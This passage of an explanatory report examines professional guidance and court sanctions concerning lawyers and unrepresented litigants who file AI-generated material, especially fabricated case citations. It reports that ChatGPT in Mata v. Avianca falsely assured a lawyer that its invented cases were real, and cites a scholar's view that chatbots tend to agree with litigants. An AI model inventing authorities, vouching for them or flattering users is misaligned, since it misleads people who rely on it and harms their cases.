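Checking is more demanding, and the committee wrote that how much is needed depends on the tool and the task. In its example, a lawyer who uses AI to summarise many long contracts need not necessarily read them all if they have already checked the tool's summaries against a smaller set and found them accurate. A tool designed for legal work, or a task such as generating ideas, may also need less checking, particularly if the lawyer has had good results with the tool before.

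The committee did not say how large the test set should be, and a small one is weaker evidence than it seems. Suppose a lawyer reads 30 contracts and finds all 30 summaries accurate. A tool that gets 9.5% of summaries wrong would still pass that test about one time in twenty, since 0.905³⁰ is roughly 0.05. It would produce about 95 faulty summaries in a collection of 1,000 contracts. To rule out an error rate of 1% with the same confidence, the lawyer would have to read about 300 contracts and find no errors.

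This flexibility does not extend to court documents. Lawyers must review AI output before filing it, including the legal analysis and citations, and correct any errors. They remain fully responsible for their other work, however much they choose to check it.

Under the opinion, lawyers also need a client's informed consent before they put the client's information into a tool that learns from what users enter, and a standard clause in the engagement letter is not enough. They must consult the client if AI output will influence a significant decision in the case. Managers must set clear policies on AI, and supervisors must make reasonable efforts to see that staff follow them.

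### Opinions since 2024

Many state bars have since issued guidance. Internet for Lawyers (2026) keeps a list of it and names competence, confidentiality, and supervision and verification as the common themes. According to NWSidebar's *Oregon Issues Ethics Opinion on AI in Law Practice* (2025), Oregon's 2025 opinion adds nothing new but confirms that the ABA's guidance applies to lawyers there. Alaska's Opinion 2025-1 is broadly similar, but NWSidebar's *New Alaska Ethics Opinion on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) highlights the opinion's point that lawyers who use AI only for research may still reveal a client's secrets in their questions.

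Like the ABA, the Washington State Bar Association says in *Advisory Opinion 202505* (2025) that lawyers must understand the AI tools they use but need not become experts. Its definition of AI includes agents and future autonomous systems as well as chatbots. The opinion quotes Ivy Grey, a writer on legal technology, who says competence "does not mean perfection, expertise, or paranoia". Lawyers who cannot evaluate a supplier themselves should get technical help. Depending on the circumstances, lawyers may also have to consider how a tool was trained and whether the training data could affect its results.

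The two committees differ in what they emphasise about checking. The ABA gives an example of a lawyer who may safely check less, while Washington's examples are all of lawyers who checked too little. One of them, Amanda, doesn't verify the cases found by a new research tool, which is advertised on its website as revolutionising legal work. Another, Lola, uses a tool that her firm has tested and that gives consistent results most of the time, and she has grown complacent about checking it because it has worked well before. The ABA would count Lola's good experience as a possible reason to check less, so a lawyer who reads both opinions may be unsure when good experience with a tool justifies checking it less.

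The Washington committee quotes with approval the ABA's view that what a lawyer must tell a client about AI depends on the circumstances, and that a lawyer may not have to mention a tool made for legal work that contractually protects confidential information. Yet the committee criticises Lola for not telling her client that AI had partly generated his documents, and for not explaining the alternatives. Read on its own, her example suggests a much wider duty to disclose than the surrounding text does.

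Both committees want firms to train and supervise their staff, and Washington's gives an example. Anne, a senior partner, introduces a research tool with a brief email and leaves further training to each user. Gabe, who works for her, uses it to draft a motion and doesn't check the result properly. Anne glances at the motion and files it, and several of the key cases it cites turn out to be hallucinated. The committee blames Anne for the poor training, the missing policy and the hasty review. It would have expected her to make Gabe a more careful user of AI, but the tenant in Cardiff has nobody to provide that training or check their work.

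Washington State Bar News' *What Washington Attorneys Need to Know Now* (2026) argues that the rules behind the opinion don't go far enough, because they never mention AI or specify what verification and disclosure require. Lawyers can face discipline if a false citation reaches the court because they didn't check it. More detailed rules would make the duty easier to follow but could soon be out of date, which is why the Washington committee wrote about general duties rather than particular products.

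### The Civil Justice Council's work on court documents

The Civil Justice Council, which advises on the civil courts in England and Wales, opened a consultation in February 2026 on whether lawyers should have to tell the court when they have used AI. Its working group did not think a declaration was necessary for most documents that lawyers draft. In *Use of AI for Preparing Court Documents* (2026), it proposed that a document setting out a party's case or legal arguments should simply name the lawyer who takes professional responsibility for it.

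The group gave practical reasons. AI is becoming so common in legal software that it may soon be hard to say whether a lawyer has used it. Naming the tool could also suggest that responsibility has moved from the lawyer to the software. Under this approach, nobody asks what the lawyer knows about AI. A lawyer who relies on an invented case in court has breached existing professional duties, whether or not they understand how chatbots work.

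Witness evidence is different because the court wants it in the witness's own words. A lawyer can check a citation but cannot easily tell whether a chatbot has made an unsure witness sound certain. The group therefore proposed that lawyers declare that they had not used AI to generate or rephrase the content of witness statements for trial. Legal Futures' *Civil and criminal courts put focus on witnesses' use of AI* (2026) reports that respondents largely agreed with the approach to lawyers' own documents but were divided about witnesses.

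The final report came out in October 2026 with 15 recommendations. Local Government Lawyer's *Civil Justice Council calls for new practice direction on AI use* reports that the group said lawyers should have no general duty to declare their use of AI, and rejected a general duty to name the tool. Witnesses of fact would have to declare that AI had not "generated or influenced" the substance of their statements. Expert witnesses could use AI, but would have to give enough detail for the other side to test their evidence. Legal Futures' *Witnesses of fact and experts "should have to declare AI use" to court* (2026) reports that the group also asked the legal regulators to consider joint guidance and to include responsible use of AI in training.

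The committee that writes the rules for the civil courts would have to put these recommendations into effect. At least one judge has already given experts an instruction that matches the Council's proposal, as *UK judge instructs expert witnesses to be transparent about AI use* (So, 2026) reported in November.

People without lawyers were outside the group's remit, but it called for urgent work on guidance for them. Its interim report quotes the judiciary's guidance, which says that these litigants "rarely have the skills independently to verify" legal information from chatbots and may not know that chatbots are prone to error. The same guidance tells judges to inform them that they are responsible for what they put before the court. Lawyers and unrepresented litigants are therefore both responsible for their documents, although the judiciary accepts that few of the litigants can check them.

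### Surveyors and doctors

Chartered surveyors value property, inspect buildings and manage construction costs. Their professional body, the Royal Institution of Chartered Surveyors (RICS), explicitly requires them to know about AI. Its standard, *Responsible use of artificial intelligence in surveying practice* (Pullinger and Rowlands, 2025), has bound members worldwide since 9 March 2026. RICS takes its standards into account in disciplinary cases and thinks judges are likely to do the same. The standard applies where AI output has a material effect on the service, for instance by recommending which part of a building to inspect for a fault.

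Members who use AI for such work must have a basic understanding of four things:

- the types of AI system, how they work, their limitations and their failure modes;
- the risk that they will produce errors;
- the inherent risk of bias;
- how they use data, and the risks that follow.

The list is close to what AI literacy courses teach, and RICS admits that its members' knowledge is uneven. In *New standard provides guidance on emerging technologies*, Ward (2026) notes that the standard leaves out technical detail, so RICS seems to use "basic" in its ordinary sense.

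Surveying firms have far more duties than individual surveyors. Before using AI for work that matters to the service, a firm must assess in writing whether AI is the most appropriate tool. The firm must also investigate the supplier, keep a register of its systems, train the relevant staff at least once a year and review a list of risks every quarter. Its policy must explain how human judgment will control the AI, for example through spot checks. An individual surveyor with a basic understanding of AI therefore works within a system that other people maintain.

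Medical regulators tend to say less about the technology. In Britain, the General Medical Council's *Artificial intelligence and innovative technologies* makes doctors responsible for the decisions they take when using AI. Those who create, test and update a tool remain responsible for that work once the tool is in use. Doctors should also discuss a new technology's uncertainties and limitations with patients, which they can hardly do without knowing them. However, the Council does not list what doctors should learn about AI.

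Other regulators ask doctors to judge the tool. The Irish Times' *AI use by doctors brings 'significant' challenges, says Medical Council* (2025) reports that Irish doctors "must have confidence in the standard of the tool". The Medical Council of New Zealand's *Guidance on using artificial intelligence in patient care* expects doctors to be satisfied that a tool is safe and suitable for the patient. Malaysia's regulator is closer to RICS. Its 2025 guideline stresses that doctors need to understand the technology so that they can interpret its output and explain decisions to patients, according to MIMS's *AI in healthcare*.

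The Professional Standards Authority, which oversees Britain's health regulators, has said that people using AI in health and social care have limited guidance. It asked how far a professional should rely on, question or ignore an AI recommendation. The General Medical Council's answer is that the doctor is responsible. This establishes who is accountable but gives little help to the doctor Selbst describes, who is looking at a diagnosis that no human can check.

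### Why checking cannot replace understanding

For citations in court documents, it hardly matters whether a lawyer knows anything about AI, as long as they verify every citation and read every case. The Civil Justice Council's approach depends on this. But some harms happen before there is any output to check. In another of Washington's examples, Frank, a criminal defence lawyer, types his client's name, strategy and plea negotiations into a public chatbot. He has disclosed his client's secrets even if the memo he gets back is perfect.

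Checking individual results can also miss bias. The ABA's Formal Opinion 517 (2025) deals with discrimination in jury selection, including by lawyers who use software to rank potential jurors. Each ranking may look reasonable even if the program systematically marks down one racial group. The ABA committee therefore wants lawyers to understand generally how the program works.

Professionals also need knowledge of a tool to decide how much of its output to check. The ABA's sliding scale works only for someone who knows roughly where a tool is reliable. A lawyer without that knowledge would have to check everything, which would often take longer than doing the work without AI.

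Professional bodies therefore require some knowledge of the technology, but most require surprisingly little. They mostly require care in the member's own field. Ordinary users may need to know more about the weaknesses of chatbots than lawyers do. A housing lawyer can spot a wrong answer about Welsh tenancies without knowing anything about chatbots, while a tenant has only her knowledge of chatbots to warn her. This is a strong argument for telling her about their weaknesses, but it does not show that she had a fair chance to learn about them, or that she can fairly be expected to know more about AI than lawyers must.

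### Which reasons for a higher standard carry over

Professionals choose to offer a service, and the law reserves some of that work for people with a licence. In return, they accept rules and the risk of losing their livelihood, but ordinary users have not agreed to this. A licence also helps other people know whom they can trust. The Civil Justice Council points out that judges can rely on a lawyer's professional duties but cannot rely in the same way on legal submissions from people without lawyers. A tenant who repeats a chatbot's mistake is therefore less likely to mislead a judge than a barrister who does the same.

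Professional training helps users check a chatbot's answers only in the field they trained in. A retired nurse who asks about a common medicine can fairly be expected to notice a wildly wrong dose, even though she no longer has a licence, but her training won't help her check an answer about inheritance tax. Training in the use of AI is easier to spread because it can be short. RICS makes firms responsible for providing it. Other employers could do the same for office workers who use AI, but people who use a chatbot at home mostly have to train themselves.

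Pay is a more complicated reason. In Washington's billing example, Maria uses AI to review a contract in two hours, including checking the output. She may charge for those two hours but not for the ten the job would once have taken, so the client pays for the checking and still saves money. Ordinary users aren't paid for the time they spend checking. Some of them, though, save a lot of money by asking a chatbot instead of a professional, and it seems fair to expect them to spend part of the saving on a check. That applies to a landlord who could afford a solicitor but would rather not pay for one, but not to a tenant who could never have afforded one, because the chatbot has saved her no money. According to the judges' guidance, a chatbot may be the only source of advice some litigants have.

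Lawyers have legal databases, colleagues and technical support. Ordinary users have fewer sources, though many can find legislation online and some can reach an advice charity before their deadline. They can fairly be expected to use the sources they can find, afford and understand. The ABA also lets lawyers rely on someone who understands a tool better than they do, so ordinary users should be able to as well. For most of them, the nearest available expert is the developer, so what they can be expected to know depends heavily on how clearly the developer explains the product's weaknesses.

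The last reason, that somebody else depends on the work, applies best to ordinary users because it concerns what a person is doing rather than their status. Clients usually cannot check their lawyer's research, and they suffer if it is wrong. Most consumers who trust a chatbot risk only their own interests, but some act for others. Suppose a man asks a chatbot whether he can crush his mother's tablets and mix them into her food. Some tablets release their drug slowly, and crushing them can deliver the whole dose at once. His mother bears the risk and may be unable to check the answer, so it is fair to expect more care of him than if the tablets were his own. That means asking a pharmacist, which takes a few minutes and requires no knowledge of AI.

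## How have courts treated lawyers who said they did not know?

Lawyers who cite cases that don't exist often say they didn't know an AI tool could invent them. Courts have rarely accepted this as a defence, because lawyers were already required to read the cases they cite. Courts can still reduce the penalty for lawyers who explain honestly what happened, and they usually increase it for lawyers who are dishonest about it.

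### What a signature certifies

Most American cases involve Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, which covers documents in civil cases in federal trial courts. Anyone who signs or files one, with or without a lawyer, certifies that its legal arguments rest on existing law or on a serious case for changing it. They certify this to the best of their knowledge, after "an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances". A judge can penalise, or "sanction", someone who breaks the rule, but only as much as needed to deter them and others from similar conduct. A law firm normally shares responsibility for what its lawyers file.

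A lawyer who gets the law wrong breaks the rule only if their inquiry was unreasonable. The test is objective, like the reasonable person standard in negligence. Judge Kai Scott of Philadelphia applied it in 2026 to a lawyer called Rajan, who had cited at least one invented case. *It Will Be Your Name and License on the Line, Not Chatgpt's*, a post on The Volokh Conspiracy, a blog written mostly by law professors, reproduces part of the ruling. Rajan blamed the errors partly on mostly doing business work and not normally practising law. Scott replied that the question was whether he should have known the citations were wrong, and that any first-semester law student knows to make sure a case supports the argument. Rajan had already paid $2,500 for the same offence, and this time the penalty was $5,000.

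Bad faith, by contrast, concerns a person's actual state of mind. A lawyer acts in bad faith by lying to the court, for instance, or by deliberately avoiding an inconvenient fact. American judges generally must find bad faith before they use their inherent power to punish abuse of the court's process. Some must also find it before punishing a lawyer under Rule 11 if they raised the problem themselves instead of acting on an opponent's request.

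A lawyer who cites ten cases from a chatbot in a filing without opening any of them may sincerely believe they are real. That belief is a good defense to an accusation of bad faith, but it does not satisfy the ordinary Rule 11 test, because the lawyer made no inquiry.

### From *Mata* to *Ledoux*

*Mata v. Avianca, Inc.* (2023), in the Southern District of New York, made the plea of ignorance famous. Roberto Mata said that a serving cart had injured his knee on a flight, and the airline argued that he had sued too late under the treaty on international air travel. Mata's lawyer, Steven Schwartz, had about 30 years' experience, all of it in state courts. His firm's research service had limited access to federal cases, so he turned to ChatGPT, which he had heard about from his family and the press and took for "a super search engine". He asked it for cases that supported his argument, and it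 made them up. Schwartz cited them in a filing. His colleague Peter LoDuca, who was admitted to practise in the federal court, read it for style and signed it.

The airline's lawyers soon reported that they could not find most of the cases. Schwartz assumed that the cases were unpublished or hard to access, and later testified, "I just never thought it could be made up." He had looked for one of them, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, and failed to find it. He also asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was real and whether the others were fake. It replied that they were all real and that he could find them in the main legal databases. In May 2023 Schwartz told the court that this assurance had misled him, but in June he said the exchange had confirmed his growing suspicion that ChatGPT was unreliable.

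Judge Kevin Castel of the Southern District of New York saw nothing "inherently improper" in using a reliable AI tool, but he held that lawyers must make sure their filings are accurate. He also found that Schwartz and LoDuca had acted in bad faith. Schwartz had not disclosed that he could not find *Varghese*, and had told the court that ChatGPT merely supplemented his research when it was his only source of legal arguments. LoDuca had falsely claimed to be on vacation to get more time. Castel imposed a joint $5,000 penalty on the two lawyers and their firm, and ordered them to write to their client and to the judges whose names appeared on the fake opinions.

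Few people had heard of AI hallucinations in early 2023, so Schwartz's original mistake about ChatGPT is understandable. Castel wrote that the record would look quite different if the lawyers had admitted what they had done when the airline or the court first questioned the cases. By then Schwartz didn't need to know anything about AI to doubt the cases, because three searches had failed to find them.

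In *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey* (2025), two English High Court judges considered the conduct of lawyers from two unrelated cases. Sarah Forey, a junior barrister, had cited five non-existent cases on behalf of a man seeking temporary housing. An earlier judge could not find that AI was to blame, according to New Law Journal's *Judge highlights perils of fake cases* (2025), but he harshly criticised the solicitors for calling the citations "cosmetic errors". He referred the legal team to their regulators and ordered them to pay some of the other side's costs. Forey denied using generative AI, but said she might have relied on AI summaries in web search results without realising what they were. In the second case, Abid Hussain said he had relied on legal research by his client, who had used AI.

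The High Court called the risks of AI in legal research "now well known" and cited warnings that professional bodies had published since 2023. It said that lawyers who use AI for research, or rely on someone who has, must check the results against authoritative sources such as the National Archives' database of judgments. The judges thought this duty was no different from a lawyer's responsibility when relying on a trainee's work or an internet search.

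Sincere ignorance can defeat an accusation of contempt of court, which can lead to prison. English judges can find contempt only if a person knew the material was false or did not honestly believe it was true, so carelessness is not enough. But the High Court rejected Forey's explanation and held that her case met the threshold for contempt proceedings. It decided against starting them partly because she was very junior, had already faced public criticism and would have to answer to her regulator. New Law Journal's *Hazards of gen AI & fictitious cases* (2025) reports that Hussain did not face contempt proceedings either. The court referred both lawyers to their regulators, having said that public criticism alone would rarely be sufficient.

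A month later, a federal judge in Alabama sanctioned three lawyers in *Johnson v. Dunn*. One of them, Matthew Reeves of the large firm Butler Snow, had used ChatGPT to add citations to two motions defending a former head of the state's prisons. He admitted that he knew about the firm's restrictions on AI and had not checked the citations. His two colleagues, whose names were on the motions, said they had not known he used ChatGPT. Judge Anna Manasco held all three responsible for failing to verify what they filed. She publicly reprimanded them, removed them from the case and referred them to the state bar. She also required them to give her order to their other clients, and to the opposing lawyers and judges in their other cases.

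The lawyers in *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, an Oregon dispute over a family winery, offered almost no explanation. Over five months they filed three briefs containing 15 fake cases and eight fabricated quotations. According to NWSidebar's *Parade of Horribles*, they offered only to file a list of corrections if the other side pursued sanctions. The judge found that they had not run the citations through a standard checking service, and noted the lead lawyer's "total lack of remorse". There was also evidence that one of the clients had helped to produce the false material. The judge therefore dismissed the clients' claims permanently. He also fined the lead lawyer $15,500, using an Oregon appeal court's formula of $500 for each fake case and $1,000 for each fake quotation. With the other side's legal fees, the total came to about $110,000.

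In *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions* (2026), the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeal court, found 16 fabricated quotations and five other serious misstatements in Heather Hersh's brief. She first said that she had relied on "publicly available versions of the cases", and did not mention AI. Under further questioning she named six databases and admitted using AI, but said she had used it only to organise her arguments and break up long paragraphs. The judges searched the summaries on three of the databases and found none of the false quotations. A fourth had no summaries, and the other two were generative AI products. The judges concluded that AI had written much or all of the brief and that Hersh had checked none of it.

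The court wrote that if ignorance of the risks of unverified AI drafting had ever been an excuse, "it is certainly no longer so". It fined Hersh $2,500 and said it would probably have imposed a lesser penalty if she had been more forthcoming. The court relied on existing rules, which it had decided were sufficient when it considered a new rule about AI in 2024.

In July 2026, a lawyer in *Ledoux v. Outliers*, a case in the federal court in Tacoma, Washington, blamed her unfamiliarity with two popular AI tools after filing several documents with dozens of inaccurate citations. She conceded that she had not verified the citations, and her "corrected" version still contained some of the false ones. According to NWSidebar's *Federal Court*, the judge called her "blind trust in these programs" unfounded and quoted the Washington bar's opinion that lawyers must use technology competently. She had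 to pay $3,000 and certify on every later filing in the case that she had independently verified all the citations.

Lawyers who quickly admit a mistake can do much better. In another Oregon case, *Green Building Initiative v. Peacock*, a firm that had cited two fake cases promptly acknowledged them and took remedial steps that satisfied the court. In August, the District of Delaware (2026) declined to sanction a lawyer who had filed AI-generated errors, partly because he appreciated how serious they were. Ignorance may therefore help explain an error, so long as the lawyer doesn't use it to avoid responsibility.

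### Do the rulings demand literacy or only checking?

Some later rulings seem to require AI literacy, although all the lawyers in these cases had also filed material without checking it properly. The Fifth Circuit referred to ignorance of AI's risks, and the judge in *Ledoux* relied on guidance that, like the American Bar Association's Opinion 512, requires lawyers to understand the technology they use. But Schwartz would not have broken Rule 11 if he had read every case before citing it, even if he had still believed that ChatGPT was a search engine.

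Knowing about AI did not protect lawyers who failed to check. Reeves knew his firm's rules. In *Leiske v. Kidd*, a Delaware case from November 2026, the lawyer chaired his firm's AI subcommittee, and the firm had an AI policy and had trained more than 200 employees. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that after the lawyer learned that quotations in his filing did not exist, he submitted a correction that removed the quotation marks but kept the inaccurate account of the cases. The court ordered him to pay $2,500 personally.

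Lawyers do need some AI literacy to check citations properly. Schwartz asked ChatGPT to confirm its own citations. Rajan said he had checked his with an AI legal research tool, and argued that the judge's standing order on AI did not clearly require a human check. Tools made for lawyers can also be wrong. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article that found hallucination rates of 17% to 33% in such tools. Current versions are probably better, but in April 2026 the Sixth Circuit, another federal appeals court, still had to deal with a lawyer who had used one.

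The only thing these lawyers needed to know about AI was that they had to check its output against the original judgment. UNC Law Library also describes a 2026 state court rule that requires the same check, with filings having to confirm that the authorities "exist and are accurately cited". To do this, a lawyer has to find and understand each case, which is mostly legal skill.

The rulings only weakly support the claim that everybody should know AI makes mistakes. Lawyers' ignorance of AI makes little difference because they already had a duty to read the cases they cite and the training to do so, while someone who asks a chatbot about a rash has no such duty or training.

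### Supervisors, co-counsel and opponents

Judges increasingly ask who else should have caught the error. In *Ayinde* the High Court told heads of barristers' chambers and managing partners to take "practical and effective measures" to make sure everyone understands their duties when using AI. It warned that courts would ask in future cases whether they had done so.

UIC Law Library's *Flood of AI-Related Sanctions Persist* describes American judges penalising firms as well as individuals. A judge in a Chicago case found 14 misrepresentations of the law in a brief for the city's housing authority, and ordered one lawyer to pay $10,000 and the firm $49,500. In *Rivera v. Triad Properties*, an Alabama judge suspended a lawyer from practising in that court for three months, removed him and his firm from the case, and ordered them to pay more than $47,000 in legal fees. Firms that had taken precautions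 did better. Manasco did not sanction Butler Snow, which had restricted the use of AI, and the Delaware court spared the firm in *Leiske*. Firms therefore have a good reason to provide training, which can protect them even though it may not protect a careless lawyer.

Courts also hold co-counsel responsible. American lawyers get their licences state by state, so a lawyer from another state often has to work with a local one, known as local counsel. In *Couvrette*, the judge had warned local counsel to participate meaningfully in the case and found that he had wilfully failed to. He had to pay 15% of the other side's fees for the affected briefs, more than $14,000.

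Local counsel in a recent Delaware case fared better. A federal magistrate judge found that three lawyers had broken the rules of professional conduct over a brief with AI-generated authorities, according to Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*. The judge imposed $3,000 sanctions on two of them but spared local counsel. He said that he had received the brief at the last minute, but he took responsibility for its errors.

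Some judges now criticise lawyers for not noticing their opponents' fabricated citations. ABA Journal's *More courts are coming down on ‘non-offending counsel’ for AI missteps* traces the trend to *Noland v. Land of the Free*, a California appeal from September 2025. The court fined the lawyer who had filed fabricated citations $10,000, but refused to award legal fees to the opposing lawyers, who had not alerted the court to the fabrications. Two months later, a Minneapolis judge called it "troubling" that a lawyer had not checked his opponent's cases, and said that the court should not be the last line of defence. The judge did not sanction the lawyer, because he had cited no fake cases himself.

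The harshest result came in a dispute over a dog. Joan Pablo Torres Campos wanted shared custody, and his former partner's lawyer cited two fake cases in a letter refusing the request. Torres's own lawyer did not notice they were fake and cited both in a proposed order, which the trial judge adopted. In March 2026 an appeal court agreed that the judge had been wrong to rely on fake cases, but held that Torres had lost the right to complain because his lawyer had contributed to the mistake.

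Thomas Wilkinson, a member of the American Bar Association's ethics committee, calls it "somewhat of a slippery slope" to sanction lawyers whose own filings are accurate. The objection is reasonable because checking an opponent's fake citations costs money, and the careless side caused the expense. But lawyers already have to answer the other side's arguments, and they can hardly do that well without reading the cases cited. UIC Law Library goes further, arguing in *Hallucinated Law vs. the Duty to Verify* that lawyers also have an ethical responsibility to report substantial misconduct involving fake citations.

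In the dog case, two lawyers and a judge dealt with the same two cases without discovering that neither existed. All three had legal training and could have looked the cases up, so we should be cautious about saying that a member of the public would obviously have noticed.

### Who the known cases involve

The main source of figures is a database of AI hallucination cases that Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, started in April 2025. He finds cases through referrals, targeted searches and automated extraction, and had identified 2,334 by 23 November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) had listed 100 confirmed or suspected cases in Britain by late October.

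Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* includes decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material, plus a few in which AI use was alleged but unconfirmed. Most entries come from the United States, partly because its court records are easier to search. Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, analysed the American entries in October and counted 885 involving people without lawyers and 587 involving lawyers. There were 4 entries involving lawyers in 2023, 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in 2026 up to early October.

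Many courts only issued a warning, so an entry does not necessarily mean the lawyer was punished. Of the 587 entries for lawyers, 116 recorded a professional sanction and 158 recorded a payment. The median payment was $3,000, and the largest was $110,000, in *Couvrette*.

The database also cannot show how often lawyers file false citations. An error appears in it only if somebody noticed it, a court wrote about it and Charlotin found the decision. Nobody knows how many errors went unnoticed, or how many lawyers used AI without making errors.

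In *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, the Stanford researcher Riana Pfefferkorn examined 114 American cases from June 2023 to October 2025 in which lawyers' filings contained AI errors. Of the 129 firms and public offices involved, half were lawyers practising alone and another 40% were firms of 2 to 25 lawyers. The errors came from the plaintiff's side in 56% of cases and from the defence in 31%. The AI tool was identified in only 34 cases, half of which involved ChatGPT.

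These figures do not prove that lawyers in small firms are more careless. Small firms make up much of the American legal profession, and the study did not compare their share of these cases with their share of all court filings. Large firms may also have staff who catch errors before filing. Still, Pfefferkorn's explanation is plausible. Lawyers in small practices often have too much work and too little support, which makes AI attractive and makes it hard to check its output. Schwartz's firm, for example, did not subscribe to the two leading legal databases.

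Pfefferkorn also found that in many of the cases the lawyer had not understood that AI tools can produce inaccurate results, even though the profession had repeatedly warned its members. Pfefferkorn holds lawyers responsible for what they file, but thinks companies should not oversell their tools or hide the tools' weaknesses.

### Have the penalties worked?

*Mata* made news around the world, yet the number of cases kept rising. eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They’re Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025) noted that Charlotin's total rose from 149 in June 2025 to 690 in December. Robert reports that the quarterly count fell during 2026, from 462 cases in the first quarter to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. At that pace, the fourth quarter would end with about 200. The recent figures may grow as Charlotin finds more decisions. They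 also cover everyone who files court documents, so they don't show whether lawyers improved as much as other people.

Better detection could explain part of the earlier rise. If courts noticed 10% of affected filings one year and 20% the next, the count would double without any change in lawyers' behaviour. eDiscovery Today doubts this explanation on the grounds that nobody has since identified many cases from 2023 and 2024. But Charlotin's database depends on court decisions, and a fake citation that nobody noticed in 2023 left no decision for him to find later.

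The recent improvement may be greater than the raw figures suggest, because use of AI is also growing. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) cites a survey in which 96% of summer associates, who are law students working at firms, said they used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier. If use across the profession grew by a fifth while cases fell by a fifth, the number of cases per user would fall by a third.

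Any fall in the count could also be partly due to errors becoming less visible, even if lawyers check no more than before. The Fifth Circuit observed that the problem now often takes the form of false quotations from real cases, which are harder to spot than invented cases.

Charlotin mostly credits better AI tools for the decline. They seem a more likely cause than deterrence, because the usual fines are a weak incentive. To use invented numbers, suppose checking a brief takes $600 worth of a lawyer's time, an unchecked brief has a 3% chance of containing a false citation, and a court would notice it half the time. With a $3,000 fine, skipping the check has an expected cost of only $45. A penalty the size of *Couvrette*'s would raise that to about $1,650. This leaves out damage to the lawyer's reputation, which may be worse than the fine. But Manasco argued in *Johnson* that if fines and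 public embarrassment were effective deterrents, there would not be so many cases to cite, and she chose other penalties.

Fines did not stop Rajan even though he knew about the risk, and at his second hearing he told the judge that he wanted whatever was reasonable and fair "to stop me from this nonsense". A lawyer who sincerely believes that a chatbot only retrieves real cases has no reason to fear even a large penalty for filing invented ones. Pfefferkorn suggests compulsory training in AI research tools and requiring every lawyer to declare in every case that they understand AI can make mistakes, but expects some lawyers to sign the declaration and file false citations anyway.

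## Are people without a lawyer held to the same standard?

American courts mostly apply the same rule about false citations to everyone who files a document, but they usually punish self-represented (pro se) litigants less severely for breaking it. Most rulings on what someone with no professional training should know about AI errors come from these litigants' cases.

People without a lawyer were also involved in 803 (60%) of the 1,345 incidents listed in Charlotin's database by April 2026, according to an updated version of *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (Cheong, Liu and colleagues, 2025). This does not prove that they are more careless than lawyers, since they appear in a great many court cases. In Canada, at least one party reported being self-represented in 65% of the family cases active in 2024 and 2025, according to Canadian Lawyer's *GenAI is changing how self-represented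 parties engage with Canada's courts*.

### Why people without lawyers turn to AI

Nan Zhong wanted to sue four universities for racial discrimination after they rejected his son. He contacted about 80 lawyers and legal organisations and could not find one to take the cases, according to Law360 Pulse's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success*. He and his son drafted their complaints with AI instead. Zhong is a software engineering manager at Google, so he probably understands computers better than most litigants, but he had no legal training.

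Pfefferkorn points out that most Americans cannot afford a lawyer, which makes free or cheap AI tools an obvious substitute.

The researchers Joshua Levy and Anand Shah found that self-represented litigants filed about 23,000 new federal lawsuits a year between 2005 and 2022, and 41,490 in 2025. A detector of AI-written text flagged 0.1% of the complaints they sampled from 2019 to 2022 and 18% of those from early 2026. Jason Tashea of the National Center for State Courts objects that nobody has shown AI caused the extra lawsuits, since economic hardship also drives people into court. Self-represented filings rose by nearly 13% between 2007 and 2013, long before chatbots. But the recent rise is about 80%, so hardship alone is unlikely to explain it.

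These litigants still win fewer than 1% of their cases. University of Miami law and AI scholar Or Cohen-Sasson thinks one reason is that a lawyer might have told them their case was weak, while a chatbot tends to agree with them. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) suggests, as a plausible inference it did not test, that people who describe their problem in everyday language, or start from a popular misconception about the law, may get more invented law in reply. If so, the people least able to recognise a false case also receive more of them.

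### The same rule for everyone

Jeffrey Kotchka had no lawyer when he appealed against a ruling on his late mother's will. Six of the eight citations in his brief were defective, and two of the cases did not exist. He told the judges that he had used AI tools, was not a trained lawyer and had not meant to mislead anyone. He also admitted that he had not checked the citations.

In *Dineen/Shibata v. Kotchka* (2026), the Arizona Court of Appeals accepted that people without a lawyer may not know that AI tools invent cases, and that they often lack convenient access to legal databases, but held that neither fact excused the self-represented litigant. The court struck out his defective citations, treated his arguments as abandoned and ordered him to pay the legal fees that the false citations had cost his sister.

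Judge Melissa May of the Indiana Court of Appeals had reasoned the same way in January 2026, in the case of Steve and Melissa Wilcox, who had cited 14 fabricated cases in a dispute with a building contractor. The Indiana Lawyer's *AI use by pro se litigants presents challenges for courts* reports that May acknowledged their "distinct challenges", including the lack of access to Westlaw and LexisNexis, the two main paid legal databases. However, she wrote that these "practical realities" did not excuse such a brief. The court imposed no sanction, but it declined to consider the couple's arguments, so they lost the appeal.

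Five months earlier, the same court had used another appeal to remind litigants that AI can invent legal authorities, as Case Clips' *Williams v. Kirch* (2025) records. It is fair to expect a lawyer in Indiana to keep up with that court's opinions, but not a homeowner, just as it would not have been fair to expect shipyard workers in the 1960s to read the guidance that the government wrote for their employers.

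In *Sheerer v. Panas* (2026), the California Court of Appeal held a father without a lawyer "to the same standard as an attorney." Thomas Panas, who was defending himself in an appeal over child support, had filed a brief that cited at least two nonexistent cases and included invented quotations. The judges disregarded the whole brief. Panas said he had not knowingly submitted false information, but the judges replied that his lack of knowledge was a direct result of his failure to verify the citations. An earlier California ruling had warned lawyers never to cite a case they had not personally read and verified, and the judges published part of their opinion to extend that warning to people without lawyers. They did not fine Panas because he had admitted his error and a fine would not have been in the children's best interests.

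Their main reason for having one standard was fairness to the other side. If a litigant cites ten invented cases, the opponent has to pay somebody to look for all ten, whoever wrote the brief. People without lawyers are also not always poor. Panas earned $19,640 a month before bonuses, so he could probably have paid a lawyer for an hour or two of checking.

### Warnings first, fines later

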